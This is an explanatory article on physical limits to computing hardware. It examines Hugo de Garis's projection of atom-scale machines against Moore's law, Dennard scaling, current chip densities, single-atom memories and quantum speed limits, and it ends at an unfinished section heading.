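# Physical limits on computing hardware and what they mean for AI: Moore's law, femtosecond switching and reversible computing

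## De Garis's projection of computing at one bit per atom

A computer stores and changes information in physical things such as charges on a wire, magnetised grains or, in principle, single atoms. Each element takes up room and needs time and energy to change state, so physics limits what any computer can do. Since the 1960s, physicists and computer scientists have tried to work out how many elements fit into a given volume, how fast each can switch, how much heat a calculation has to give off, and how big a machine can get before heat and signal delay make extra size useless. These limits matter for artificial intelligence because cheap computing power is one of the main reasons for its recent progress.

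In 2008, Hugo de Garis answered all of these questions very optimistically in *The Artilect War*. He was a computer scientist at Xiamen University in China, where he directed a project to build an artificial brain. He projected that a handheld machine would out-compute the human brain by a factor of 10^24, and an asteroid-sized one by 10^36. He used these projections to argue that humanity would have to choose whether to build machines of godlike intelligence, a choice he expected to end in a war that killed billions.

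### The units

A bit is a 0 or a 1. A bit flip, or switching event, is one change of a physical two-state element from 0 to 1 or back. Computer makers usually count FLOPs (floating-point operations) instead. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and takes many bit flips, with more needed at higher numerical precision. We can use a thousand flips per FLOP as a rough figure here.

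An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^24 is 24 orders of magnitude. A femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds, so an element that flips once every femtosecond flips 10^15 times a second.

Power is measured in watts, or joules per second, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. For single atoms, the natural unit of energy is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, which sets the scale of random thermal motion. At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 x 10^-21 joules. If only about kT of energy separates an element's 0 from its 1, heat alone will keep flipping it between the two.

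It also matters how much of its energy a device dissipates, or turns into heat. A switch can store a good deal of energy while it works and dissipate only part of it, just as a pendulum loses only a little energy to friction on each swing. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a survey of the limits on very large computers, points out that quantum mechanics requires a fast switch to have this energy but not to dissipate it.

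### The premises

The argument of the 2008 paper runs as follows.

1. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every year or two, continues until transistors reach atomic size. By about 2020 one atom stores one bit, and a hand-held object stores 10^24 bits. De Garis calls such an object an Avogadro machine.
2. An atom can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond.
3. Reversible computing, a style of computing that never destroys information, generates no heat. Circuits can then fill three dimensions, and there is no limit to their size.
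4. Nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, makes it possible to build these machines.
5. The human brain processes about 10^16 bits a second.

From these he concludes that a hand-held machine flips about 10^40 bits a second and an asteroid-sized one 10^52.

The paper covers each premise in only a few lines. De Garis (2001) had given his reasons at more length in *The Artilect War*, a book draft with the same title. For storage, he proposed that an atom with an electron in a raised energy level could count as a 1 and an unexcited atom as a 0. Most excited atoms drop back spontaneously within nanoseconds, so this would make a poor memory, but the argument doesn't depend on that encoding. The parts that read the bit matter more, because they are also made of atoms. Sandberg reports an estimate by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler of about ten atoms per bit with those parts included.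 This lowers the projection by one order of magnitude, which is too little to undermine the argument.

The femtosecond figure has less support. *Femtocomputing* (De Garis, Batty and Ce, 2005) says that switching times at this scale are "likely to be in femtoseconds" and refers to a 1994 work by Walls. Sandberg gives a physical reason for a number of that size. Above 10^15 transitions a second, the energy in each transition exceeds the energy of a chemical bond, and the machine starts to break apart. By this argument, a femtosecond is roughly the shortest switching time that molecular matter could survive, but De Garis used it as the ordinary switching time of every atom.

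The 2001 draft begins its discussion of heat with the AND gate, a basic circuit with two inputs and one output. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations, so the gate destroys information, which produces heat. A Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs, and its inputs can always be recovered from its outputs. A computer built entirely from such gates could run forwards, copy the answer, and then run backwards to its starting state without losing information. De Garis thought this might take twice as long. He also wrote that copying the answer "might generate a little bit of heat", but left this out in 2008.

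The physicist Michael Nielsen and Sandberg had already debated this step on a mailing list. In *Forbes Magazine discusses AI and the Singularity (well, kinda)* (1998), Nielsen asked what would happen to Moore's law after 2020, when components would be the size of atoms and dissipate about kT per operation. Sandberg replied that reversible logic could deal with the heat. Nielsen thought that unlikely, because the reversible designs he knew of had higher fundamental error rates. In a survey a year later, Sandberg partly conceded the point, noting that error correction is inherently irreversible because several faulty states have to end up as the same correct one. He still expected the energy cost to be modest.

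### The arithmetic

De Garis puts the hand-held figure at "roughly" 10^40 flips a second, but 10^24 atoms each flipping 10^15 times a second make 10^39. His higher figure does fit a real apple, the object he uses to picture Avogadro's number, 6 x 10^23, as a count of molecules. A 180-gram apple is mostly water and contains nearly 2 x 10^25 atoms, which would give about 10^40 flips a second. With his stated 10^24 atoms, the lead over the brain is 23 orders of magnitude rather than 24.

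De Garis's asteroid estimate is looser. A rate of 10^52 flips a second implies 10^37 atoms, which would make an asteroid of ordinary rock about 600 metres across. An earlier version of the calculation, in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), gives 10^55 flips a second for an asteroid "hundreds of kilometers across". He gave it 10^36 atoms, which would yield only 10^51 flips a second, whereas a real asteroid of that width has more than 10^43 atoms. If his premises hold, these discrepancies matter little to his argument.

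Moore's law accounts for only part of de Garis's total. A cube of 10^24 atoms has 10^8 atoms along each edge and 10^16 on each face. Moore's law describes how many transistors fit on the surface of a chip, so even if it continued down to single atoms, it would fill only one face of the cube. The remaining eight orders of magnitude come from stacking a hundred million such layers, which de Garis can assume only if the layers stay cool.

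Suppose each atom works with the energy of one chemical bond, which Sandberg puts at 6 x 10^-19 joules, or about 150 kT. The whole machine then stores 600,000 joules, about the energy released by 150 grams of TNT. If it turned all of this energy into heat at every flip, it would give off 6 x 10^20 watts, several thousand times the sunlight that falls on the Earth. If each flip instead erased one bit using the minimum energy physics allows, about 2.9 x 10^-21 joules at room temperature, the total would still be 3 x 10^18 watts. To run on 100 watts, the machine could erase a bit in only about one of every 3 x 10^16 flips, and all the other flips would have to release no heat. De Garis recognized the problem and wrote that ordinary circuits at atomic scale would explode. His projection therefore depends on almost perfectly reversible computing.

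The product also counts flips regardless of whether they can be coordinated. De Garis and colleagues point out that a signal travels only about 300 molecule lengths in a femtosecond. They conclude that a central memory and processor would be hopeless, and that the program would have to be spread through the whole volume. In an Avogadro machine eight centimetres wide, each atom would flip more than 250,000 times while light crossed the machine.

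### The brain estimate

For the brain, de Garis multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 synapses (connections) per neuron and by 10 bits a second per synapse, which gives 10^16 bits a second. Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989) had made much the same calculation and checked it in two other ways. The first check was based on energy: sending a nerve impulse one millimetre takes about 5 x 10^-15 joules, so a brain running on 10 watts can power 2 x 10^15 such steps a second, and Merkle estimated roughly one synapse per millimetre. The second scaled up from the retina, whose workings are better understood, and gave 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second. Merkle settled on a range of 10^13 to 10^16, with de Garis's number at the top.

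Newer inputs also lower the estimate slightly. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) uses textbook values of 8.6 x 10^10 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. De Garis describes his 10 bits a second as a maximum rate, so the average should be lower. Assuming an average of 0.5 to 4 signals a second at each synapse gives a total of 5 x 10^13 to 4 x 10^15 synaptic events a second.

Counting each signal at a synapse as one bit flip underestimates the brain's computing, because the signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by some amount, and imitating that takes at least a little arithmetic. FLOPs are no better as a unit. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that brains do no floating-point arithmetic, so any figure in FLOPs is a translation. That paper adopts 10^15 FLOP a second from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*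 (2020). Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, found 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) keeps De Garis's number but states it as 10^16 FLOP a second, and warns that a "brain-equivalent" is a reference unit, not a claim that this much computing reproduces a mind.

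Carlsmith has a good analogy for the problem with asking for the exact equivalent. Someone who studies a steel bridge can work out a number of bricks that would be enough to build another bridge across the same river. But the question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no answer until the person asking says what they want to know.

The choice of brain estimate makes little difference to de Garis's projection. At a thousand bit flips per FLOP, a brain performing 10^15 FLOP a second makes 10^18 flips a second, 21 orders of magnitude fewer than the hand-held machine. At 10^21 FLOP a second, the gap is still 15 orders of magnitude. *Does a label survive the loop?* calculates that a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature could physically rewrite at most 6.7 x 10^21 bits a second, which leaves a gap of 17 orders of magnitude. Since no reasonable estimate of the brain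 closes the gap, whether the projection holds depends on the machine.

The choice of what to count does matter, though. In the 2001 draft, de Garis also compared an asteroid with the brain by storage. He allowed a trillion bits to simulate each of 10^10 neurons, divided these into an asteroid of 10^40 atoms, and got 10^18 brains. He added that they would think a million times faster than people, because electronic signals travel a million times faster than nerve impulses, which brings the total to 10^24 times one brain. Counting raw flips for the same 10^40 atoms gives 10^39 times. The two answers differ by fifteen orders of magnitude because the first counts what it would take to run a brain and the second counts how often atoms can flip. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports a modern version of this gap, in which the main hardware bottlenecks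 in simulating a mammalian brain are now memory capacity and the bandwidth of connections, not raw processing power. De Garis granted that speed and size are prerequisites for intelligence but not the same thing as intelligence.

### Laws, engineering limits and trends

The argument mixes laws of physics, engineering limits and trends, which hold under different conditions. A law of physics applies to every possible device. For example, no signal travels faster than light, whatever the machine is made of. An engineering limit applies to one technology. A stack of ordinary silicon chips overheats, but a circuit that works on another principle might not. A trend, such as Moore's law, is a pattern in past data that lasts only as long as its causes do. Companies kept Moore's law going by spending money on smaller transistors, and nothing in physics guaranteed that they would succeed by 2020 or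 at all.

De Garis tends to move from claims about physics to forecasts without distinguishing them. That an atom could store a bit is a fairly safe claim about physics, but the date comes from extrapolating Moore's law. The shift is hardest to notice in the premise about heat. Physics sets a minimum for the heat released by erasing a bit and no such minimum for a step that erases nothing, but a machine that erases nothing may still produce heat. Whether real circuits can come close to running without heat is an engineering question, and the nanotechnology premise is a forecast that engineers will succeed in building ones that do.

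| Claim | Kind of claim | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per atom by about 2020 | Trend for the date, physics for the density | Moore's law and how far chips are from one bit per atom; How fast and how densely physics lets matter compute |
| An atom switches in a femtosecond | Physics for the limit, engineering for a working switch | How fast and how densely physics lets matter compute; Femtosecond switches in the laboratory |
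| Ordinary computing at this density would be too hot | Physics for the minimum, engineering for present chips | The minimum heat of erasing a bit; How efficient conventional chips can become |
| Reversible computing generates no heat | Physics for the principle, engineering for the practice | Computing without erasing information; Reversible circuits that have been built or designed |
| Nanotechnology can build the machines | Forecast about engineering | Moore's law and how far chips are from one bit per atom; Reversible circuits that have been built or designed |
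| A machine can be of any size | Physics and engineering together | How heat removal and signal delay limit a large computer |
| Machines will exceed the brain by 24 to 36 orders of magnitude | Conclusion from all of the above | What hardware limits imply for the growth of AI; What the limits and trends together support |

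## Moore's law and how far chips are from one bit per atom

De Garis reached one bit per atom by extending Moore's law to about 2020, so his date depends on what that law describes.

Gordon Moore was running research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits (complete circuits on one piece of silicon), when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He explained that adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper, because the same silicon in the same package carries more of them. Beyond some number, so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore expected this number to reach 1,000 by 1970 and, if it kept doubling every year, 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he extrapolated from five data points covering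 1959 to 1964.

Moore's law is therefore about the number of components on a chip when the cost per component is lowest, and only indirectly about their size. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed the growth in components per chip since 1959, a factor of about 65,000, to three causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised the density by a factor of about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer layouts, which wasted less silicon on isolation and wiring. Moore thought that better layouts could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling to slow to once every two years by the end of the decade.

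Moore also said that devices were still far from any limit set by the atomic structure of matter. The lines on a 1975 chip were five micrometres wide, or about 20,000 silicon atoms.

### Dennard scaling

The gains in computers' speed and efficiency came from a set of rules that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out in the early 1970s. These rules are separate from Moore's law, which describes the increase in density but often gets credit for all three gains.

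In the usual kind of transistor, a voltage on an electrode called the gate lets current flow through a channel of silicon beneath it. A thin insulating layer separates the two. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, asked what happens if an engineer divides every length and every voltage by the same number κ, and multiplies by κ the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct. The electric field inside the device stays the same, because voltage and distance shrink together. Everything else then follows:

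- The current and the capacitance (the charge needed per volt) each fall by κ.
- The switching delay is proportional to voltage times capacitance divided by current, so it also falls by κ.
- The power of each circuit is voltage times current, so it falls by κ².
- The area of each circuit falls by κ² too, so the power per unit area doesn't change.

With κ = 2, a chip of the same size carries four times as many transistors, each switching twice as fast, and gives off no more heat. The IBM group tested the rules by building transistors with κ = 5. When they rescaled the small device's voltages and currents by five, its curves closely matched those of the large one.

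They also found two things that didn't scale. The first was the delay along a wire. A wire's cross-section shrinks by κ² while its length shrinks only by κ, so its resistance rises, and the delay stays the same while the transistors at its ends get faster. The second was leakage, the small current that a transistor still passes when it is off. The gate voltage needed to suppress it depends on temperature, not on the size of the device. At room temperature, cutting the current by a factor of ten takes at least 60 millivolts, so a transistor that turns on at 300 millivolts can cut its leakage by at most a factor of 100,000. Halving that threshold to 150 millivolts makes the leakage about 300 times larger.

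Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reviewed CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present chips, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005). They found that the supply voltage of microprocessors fell roughly in step with feature size from the mid-1990s, from 5 volts to a little over 1 volt at the 130-nanometre generation. After that it hardly moved, because designers couldn't lower the threshold voltage any further without too much leakage. Power density had already risen about thirtyfold while the supply voltage was still falling, mainly because designers raised clock rates faster than the transistors themselves sped up.

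Supply voltages have not fallen as far as expected. In his lecture *Moore's Law*, DeBenedictis (2010) recalled learning as a student in the 1970s that they would fall to about 0.13 volts, and said the industry was still predicting 0.4 to 0.5 volts in its 2001 roadmap. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, use 0.65 volts in an example of a modern chip.

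Once the voltage stops falling, shrinking the transistors makes a chip hotter. The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so at a fixed voltage it falls only by a factor of κ, while the number of transistors per unit area rises by κ². With κ = 2, the heat per unit area doubles even if the clock rate stays the same, and quadruples if the clock speeds up as Dennard's rules allow. Chip makers responded in the mid-2000s by holding clock rates nearly flat, adding more processor cores and leaving more of each chip idle at any moment. DeBenedictis pointed out that halving the line width gives three extra transistors for each one, but a designer may have to keep the extra ones switched off.

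Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, since chips would have melted. That seems right about the first forty years, but transistor counts kept rising after Dennard scaling failed, because chipmakers gave up the gains in speed. By 2008, when de Garis published, density was still improving but no longer brought a proportional gain in speed or energy efficiency. The section on the efficiency of conventional chips covers the later record of energy per operation.

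### What "2 nm" measures

Chip makers name each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, after a length. That length was once a real measurement on the chip, such as the length of the gate or half the spacing between neighbouring wires. Makers later changed the shape of the transistor and found other ways to save area, but kept reducing the number in the name as if every length had shrunk. The labels now identify generations of technology and don't describe the size of every feature, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

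Node names have drifted far from transistors' physical dimensions. The industry's 2022 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems projects that the node label will fall from "3 nm" to "0.5 nm" by 2037, while the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres. If transistors shrank in the same proportion in the other direction, each would take up 63% of its former area, so density would less than double in fifteen years. In the roadmap, further gains come from stacking transistors on top of each other.

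Each generation of chips has a label, such as "2 nm", that is about 0.7 times the one before. The gates on a "2 nm" chip are roughly 200 silicon atoms apart. If the label were the transistor's actual width, the transistor would be eight atoms wide and the atomic limit would be about six generations away.

### Chips in late 2026

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms, began volume production with a process called N2 in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*, which cites the company's website. TSMC says N2 fits 15% more transistors in the same area than the earlier N3E process on a chip that mixes logic with memory, and up to 20% more on a chip with logic alone. N2 chips also run 10 to 15% faster at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. N2's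 share of TSMC's sales rose from 3% in the second quarter to 8% in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

The announced successors bring gains of similar size or smaller. TSMC (2025) introduced A14, planned for production in 2028, and the company has since said it will be about 20% denser than N2. TSMC (2026) added A13, a shrink of A14 that takes up 6% less area and is due in 2029. A12, also due in 2029, delivers power from the back of the chip. N2U, a refinement of N2 due in 2028, raises logic density by only 2 to 3%. These are the manufacturer's targets, and customers' chips may gain less.

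Together, A14 and A13 would raise density by a factor of about 1.28 between late 2025 and 2029, whereas doubling every two years would raise it roughly fourfold. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that a new generation now takes five to seven years from development to large-scale production (TechNews, *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場*, 2026), so an unexpected jump in density before the early 2030s looks unlikely.

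Memory density has slowed more than logic density. Processors keep the data they are working on in SRAM, a fast memory that normally uses six transistors per bit. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell measured 0.021 square micrometres in its N5 process of 2020 and was no smaller in N3E. In N2 it measures about 0.0175, a reduction of a sixth in five years. Memory density matters more to de Garis's premise than logic density because he counted stored bits.

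Moore's original law was about cost, which is harder to establish. At an industry conference in 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented figures in which the price buyers pay for a transistor had stayed roughly flat since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC keeps about 66% of its revenue after production costs, so the cost of making a transistor could be falling even if its price isn't. If Shah is right, the economic part of Moore's law ended for TSMC's customers more than a decade ago, while the number of transistors on a chip continued to grow.

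Much of the remaining growth comes from using more silicon. A lithography machine can print only about 860 square millimetres in one exposure, an area called a reticle, so makers join several chips inside one package. TSMC now produces packages of 5.5 reticles. For 2028 it plans packages of 14 reticles, with room for about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. For 2029 it plans a 40-reticle system on a whole wafer. Going from 5.5 to 40 reticles would multiply the area by about seven in about three years, compared with a gain of 1.28 times from smaller transistors. TSMC also plans to stack one A14 chip directly on another from 2029.

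Larger packages make computers more powerful, but they don't bring transistors any closer to the size of an atom. They belong with the growth in chip area in Moore's 1975 breakdown. Stacking is closer to what de Garis had in mind, although going from two layers of logic to his hundred million is a different kind of problem. Moore said integrated circuits could stay cool partly because they are flat, which puts every source of heat close to a surface.

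### Counting the atoms

Nvidia's H100, an AI processor introduced in 2022, is about 25 doublings away from one bit per atom, if each transistor counts as one bit. It has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon, or 10,175 square nanometres per transistor. Silicon contains about 50 atoms per cubic nanometre, so if the working part of the chip is 50 nanometres deep, there are about 25 million atoms per transistor. The number of transistors in the same silicon would have to double about 25 times to reach one per atom.

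The depth is an assumption, but the answer isn't very sensitive to it. A depth of 100 nanometres would add one doubling, and 25 nanometres would remove one. Including the few micrometres of wiring above the transistors would add five or six.

Two figures for the area per transistor on N2 are reasonable starting points. TSMC's N3E has about 1.3 times the density of N5 on a typical mixed chip, and N2 adds 15% to that, so an H100 redesigned for N2 would need about 6,800 square nanometres per transistor. Analysts at TechInsights estimate that N2's densest logic has 313 million transistors per square millimetre, or 3,200 square nanometres each.

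TSMC reports that its N2 process fits about 38 million bits of SRAM memory into each square millimetre. Flash memory, which holds data with the power off, is much denser because manufacturers stack its memory cells in layers. In 2025, Samsung engineers described a flash chip with more than 400 layers and 28 billion bits per square millimetre. Each bit takes up about 36 square nanometres of chip area, but the stack is about 16 micrometres tall if each layer is 40 nanometres thick.

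| Element | Area (nm²) | Depth (nm) | Atoms | Doublings from one atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one transistor | 10,175 | 50 | 25 million | 24.6 |
| N2, one transistor on a typical chip | 6,800 | 50 | 17 million | 24.0 |
| N2, one transistor in the densest logic | 3,200 | 50 | 8 million | 22.9 |
| N2, one bit of SRAM | 26,000 | 50 | 66 million | 26.0 |
| Stacked flash, one bit | 36 | 16,000 | 29 million | 24.8 |

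Flash has hundreds of layers, which give it more than 700 times as many bits per square millimetre as SRAM, yet it uses about as many atoms per bit as the H100 uses per transistor. Stacking puts cells in space that was previously empty or held only supporting silicon, but doesn't make each cell much smaller.

Moore wrote in 1965 that components could sit two thousandths of an inch apart, which gives each one about 2,600 square micrometres. The H100 is 250,000 times denser, an increase of 18 doublings in 57 years. Shrinking its transistors sideways until each covered a single atom would take another 17 doublings, and using every atomic layer in the 50 nanometres of depth would take seven or eight more. At the pace of TSMC's plans for 2025 to 2029, these roughly 25 doublings would take well over 200 years, but shrinking will stop or a different technology will take over long before then.

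### Bits on single atoms

Physicists have instead started with single atoms and tried to store information on them. Their main tool is the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp metal needle less than a nanometre above a surface. A small current crosses the gap, and it changes so sharply with distance that it can reveal individual atoms. With a suitable voltage or current, the needle can also move an atom or change its state.

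The largest memory of this kind holds about a kilobyte. Kalff, Rebergen, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2016), in *A Kilobyte Rewritable Atomic Memory*, covered a copper crystal with a layer of chlorine atoms that had some gaps. Each bit is a chlorine atom next to a gap. The needle can slide the atom into the gap, which leaves a new gap where the atom was, and the two arrangements stand for 0 and 1. The team wrote about 8,000 bits at 502 terabits per square inch, several hundred times the density of a hard disk at the time. Each bit takes up 1.3 square nanometres, or about ten positions in the chlorine layer.

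The memory worked at up to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Reading or rewriting a block of 64 bits took minutes.

In *Reading and Writing Single-Atom Magnets*, Natterer, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2017) came closer to a literal bit per atom. They placed holmium atoms on a thin film of magnesium oxide at about one degree above absolute zero. Each atom is a magnet that can point up or down, and a pulse of current from the needle of a scanning tunneling microscope switches its direction. The atoms kept their direction for hours. The team built a two-bit memory from them and wrote and read all four combinations. A later experiment by some of the same researchers found that holmium atoms stayed stable for many minutes at 35 kelvin and began to flip on their own at 45 kelvin.

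Atomic-scale memory can be stable at room temperature. In *Lithography for Robust and Editable Atomic-Scale Silicon Devices and Memories*, Achal, Rashidi, Croshaw and colleagues (2018) stored 192 bits on a silicon surface covered with hydrogen. They wrote a bit by removing a hydrogen atom and erased it by putting one back. The density was 1.1 petabits per square inch, about twice that of the chlorine memory. The memory is stable because strong chemical bonds hold the hydrogen in place, but those bonds also make the atoms harder to move deliberately.

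A rough calculation shows why strong bonds are enough to keep bits stable. An atom flips by accident when it gains enough thermal energy to cross the barrier between its two states. It makes about 10^13 attempts a second, and if the barrier is N times kT, each attempt has a probability of about e^-N of crossing it. For an Avogadro machine of 10^24 bits to have only one such error in ten years, N has to be about 105, which at room temperature means a barrier of 4.3 x 10^-19 joules. That is less than the energy of the typical chemical bond in Sandberg's survey. So physics doesn't seem to prevent atoms from holding bits reliably at room temperature, and this part of de Garis's premise is sound.

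### Addressing, switching and wiring an atom

A computer also has to find each bit, change it quickly and use its value to change others. In the memories above, a microscope finds and changes the bits. It weighs many kilograms and works on one atom at a time. Reading 10^24 bits with one needle, at a minute for every 64 bits, would take about 3 x 10^16 years, roughly two million times the age of the universe. More needles would help, but each one contains a huge number of atoms and has to hover over an exposed surface, so it couldn't reach bits inside a solid block, where nearly all of de Garis's bits would be.

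Ordinary memory chips address their cells with a grid. Each cell sits where a row wire crosses a column wire, so a million cells need only 2,000 wires. If the cells were single atoms packed side by side, the wires would have to be one atom wide, with no room between them for insulation. Insulation reached its limit while transistors were still far larger than an atom. In the early 2000s, Frank observed in *Physical Limits of Computing* that the insulating layer under the gate was already only a few atoms thick in some experimental devices and could not shrink further. Electrons tunnel through anything thinner. Dennard and colleagues had also shown that wires have more resistance as they get narrower.

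Switching is more demanding than storage. A transistor has to let a small signal control a current strong enough to drive the next transistor, so that the signal doesn't fade as it passes through a chain of them. A holmium atom can store a bit by pointing up or down, but it doesn't affect its neighbour in a way that would carry out a calculation.

The single-atom transistor is a partial step towards one bit per atom. Fuechsle, Miwa, Mahapatra and colleagues (2012), in *A Single-Atom Transistor*, used a scanning tunnelling microscope to place one phosphorus atom in a silicon crystal, accurate to a single position in the lattice. Electrodes on either side let electrons pass through the atom one at a time, and a voltage on nearby gates turned the flow on and off. The device worked at a small fraction of a degree above absolute zero. Although its active part is a single atom, the electrodes and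 gates extend for tens of nanometres around it, so the complete device isn't noticeably smaller than a transistor on a commercial chip.

Since then, work on phosphorus atoms in silicon has moved towards quantum computing, where even a few well-controlled atoms are valuable. In *An 11-Qubit Atom Processor in Silicon* (2025), a team at the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing linked nine phosphorus nuclei and two electrons into a working processor. It allows far more control over its atoms than the 2012 device did, but it was not designed for density and also needs extreme cold.

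Dense atomic wiring may still be possible. Chemists can make molecules that conduct, and Drexler's estimate of ten atoms per bit, including the parts that read it, doesn't violate any law of physics. But nobody has built the machine he was estimating for. The chlorine memory also uses about ten surface positions per bit, not counting the copper crystal underneath or the microscope above.

### The 2020 date

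De Garis predicted when chips would reach one bit per atom, but his date was far too early. In late 2026, the most advanced processors use around ten million atoms per transistor, and memory uses tens of millions per bit.

The miss was foreseeable, because Moore's law at its usual pace would not have reached atomic scale by 2020. Chips of 2001, the year of de Garis's book draft, were labelled 130-nanometre. If that were the real width of a transistor, shrinking it to the spacing of silicon atoms, about a quarter of a nanometre, would take 18 doublings of density. At one doubling every two years, that would take until 2037. Frank similarly extended the industry's 1999 roadmap and found that wires would approach atomic width in about 2040 to 2050, unless the trend levelled off first. One doubling a year would lead to 2019, so de Garis may have used the yearly rate that Moore had abandoned in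 1975.

Others trusted the curve too. DeBenedictis recalled supercomputing workshops where many participants treated Moore's law as a fact of physics that could overrule the finite size of atoms. In the same lecture, he said the industry's roadmap could encourage this belief, because its compilers set exponential improvement as the target and then scheduled the inventions needed to meet it. The roadmap's smooth line showed what the industry wanted to achieve, and it held only as long as those inventions arrived on time.

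De Garis got the date wrong, but this error only partly undermines his projection. With present-day cells, at 25 million atoms per bit, a solid block of 10^24 atoms would hold 4 x 10^16 bits, or about five petabytes, which is 7.4 orders of magnitude below his figure. He claimed a lead over the brain of 23 or 24 orders of magnitude, so about 16 would remain, provided that the cells filled the whole block and each one switched in a femtosecond without producing heat.

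## How fast and how densely physics lets matter compute

De Garis needed every atom in his machine to flip once a femtosecond, but he gave almost no reason for that figure. Quantum mechanics provides one, because a system with a fixed amount of energy can pass through only a limited number of different states per second.

Two quantum states are orthogonal, or fully distinguishable, if some measurement can tell them apart every time. For example, a bit that goes from a definite 0 to a definite 1 moves to an orthogonal state. The quantum speed limit is the shortest time in which a system with a given energy can make such a move.

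### Energy sets a shortest time

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle has a version for energy and time, but for almost twenty years nobody could say clearly what an "uncertainty in time" was. Deffner and Campbell (2017), in *Quantum speed limits*, a review of the subject, credit Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm with the answer. The time in question is how long the system takes to change. A quantum system often has no single energy, only a range of possible energies with different probabilities. If ΔE is the standard deviation of that range, the time t to reach an orthogonal state obeys

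t ≥ h/(4ΔE),

where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 x 10^-34 joule-seconds.

A state with one exact energy never changes in any measurable way. Change requires a combination of energies, each with a phase that turns at its own rate. The wider the spread of energies, ΔE, the sooner the phases drift apart. The proof tracks p, the probability of still finding the system in its starting state. The general uncertainty relation limits how fast any measurable average can change, and for p the maximum rate is (2ΔE/ħ)√(p(1−p)), where ħ is h/2π. At that rate, p takes πħ/(2ΔE), or h/(4ΔE), to fall from 1 to 0.

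The Mandelstam-Tamm limit has a gap. A system with a tiny chance of a very high energy can have a huge ΔE and a small average energy, so a limited supply of energy doesn't by itself limit the speed. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, closed the gap with a second limit:

t ≥ h/(4E),

where E is the average energy above the ground state, the lowest energy the system can have.

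Their proof is short. We can picture each possible energy E_n as an arrow whose length is its probability and which turns at a rate of E_n/ħ. All the arrows start in the same direction and add up to 1. The system reaches an orthogonal state when they add up to zero, so their horizontal parts (the cosines) and vertical parts (the sines) both cancel. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). If we set x = E_n t/ħ and average over all the arrows, the cosine and sine terms are zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, where E is the average energy. This is the limit. Intuitively, when the average energy is low, most of the arrows turn slowly, so they take longer to cancel.

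Both limits always hold, so the longer of the two times applies. Deffner and Campbell report a proof by Levitin and Toffoli that a system can reach both only in an equal combination of the ground state and a state of energy 2E. Such a system moves between two orthogonal states 4E/h times a second. Margolus and Levitin found that a system passing through a long series of mutually orthogonal states can go at most half as fast, about 3 x 10^33 steps a second for each joule. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) adds that a state with some probability in every energy level can never quite reach the limit. This includes the state of anything in thermal equilibrium above absolute zero.

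Dividing the same energy among more switches doesn't increase the total number of operations per second. As Lloyd (2000) points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, a thousand switches that share the energy of one each run a thousand times more slowly.

### Bremermann's limit

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. His limit is the total energy of a mass, mc², divided by h, which comes to 1.36 x 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram. The Margolus-Levitin rate for the same mass is exactly four times as high, so people easily confuse the two.

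Bremermann derived his limit on how fast a system can process or transmit bits by combining Claude Shannon's theory of how much information a noisy channel can carry with Heisenberg's uncertainty relation for energy and time. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein objected that the noise energy in Shannon's theory is not the energy uncertainty in Heisenberg's relation. Lloyd lists further criticisms, including that Bremermann ignored cases in which several states share the same energy. Margolus and Levitin avoid these problems because they count changes of state and make no claim about messages. Bremermann's number is still a reasonably good estimate, even though his argument for it is flawed.

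### What a femtosecond flip needs

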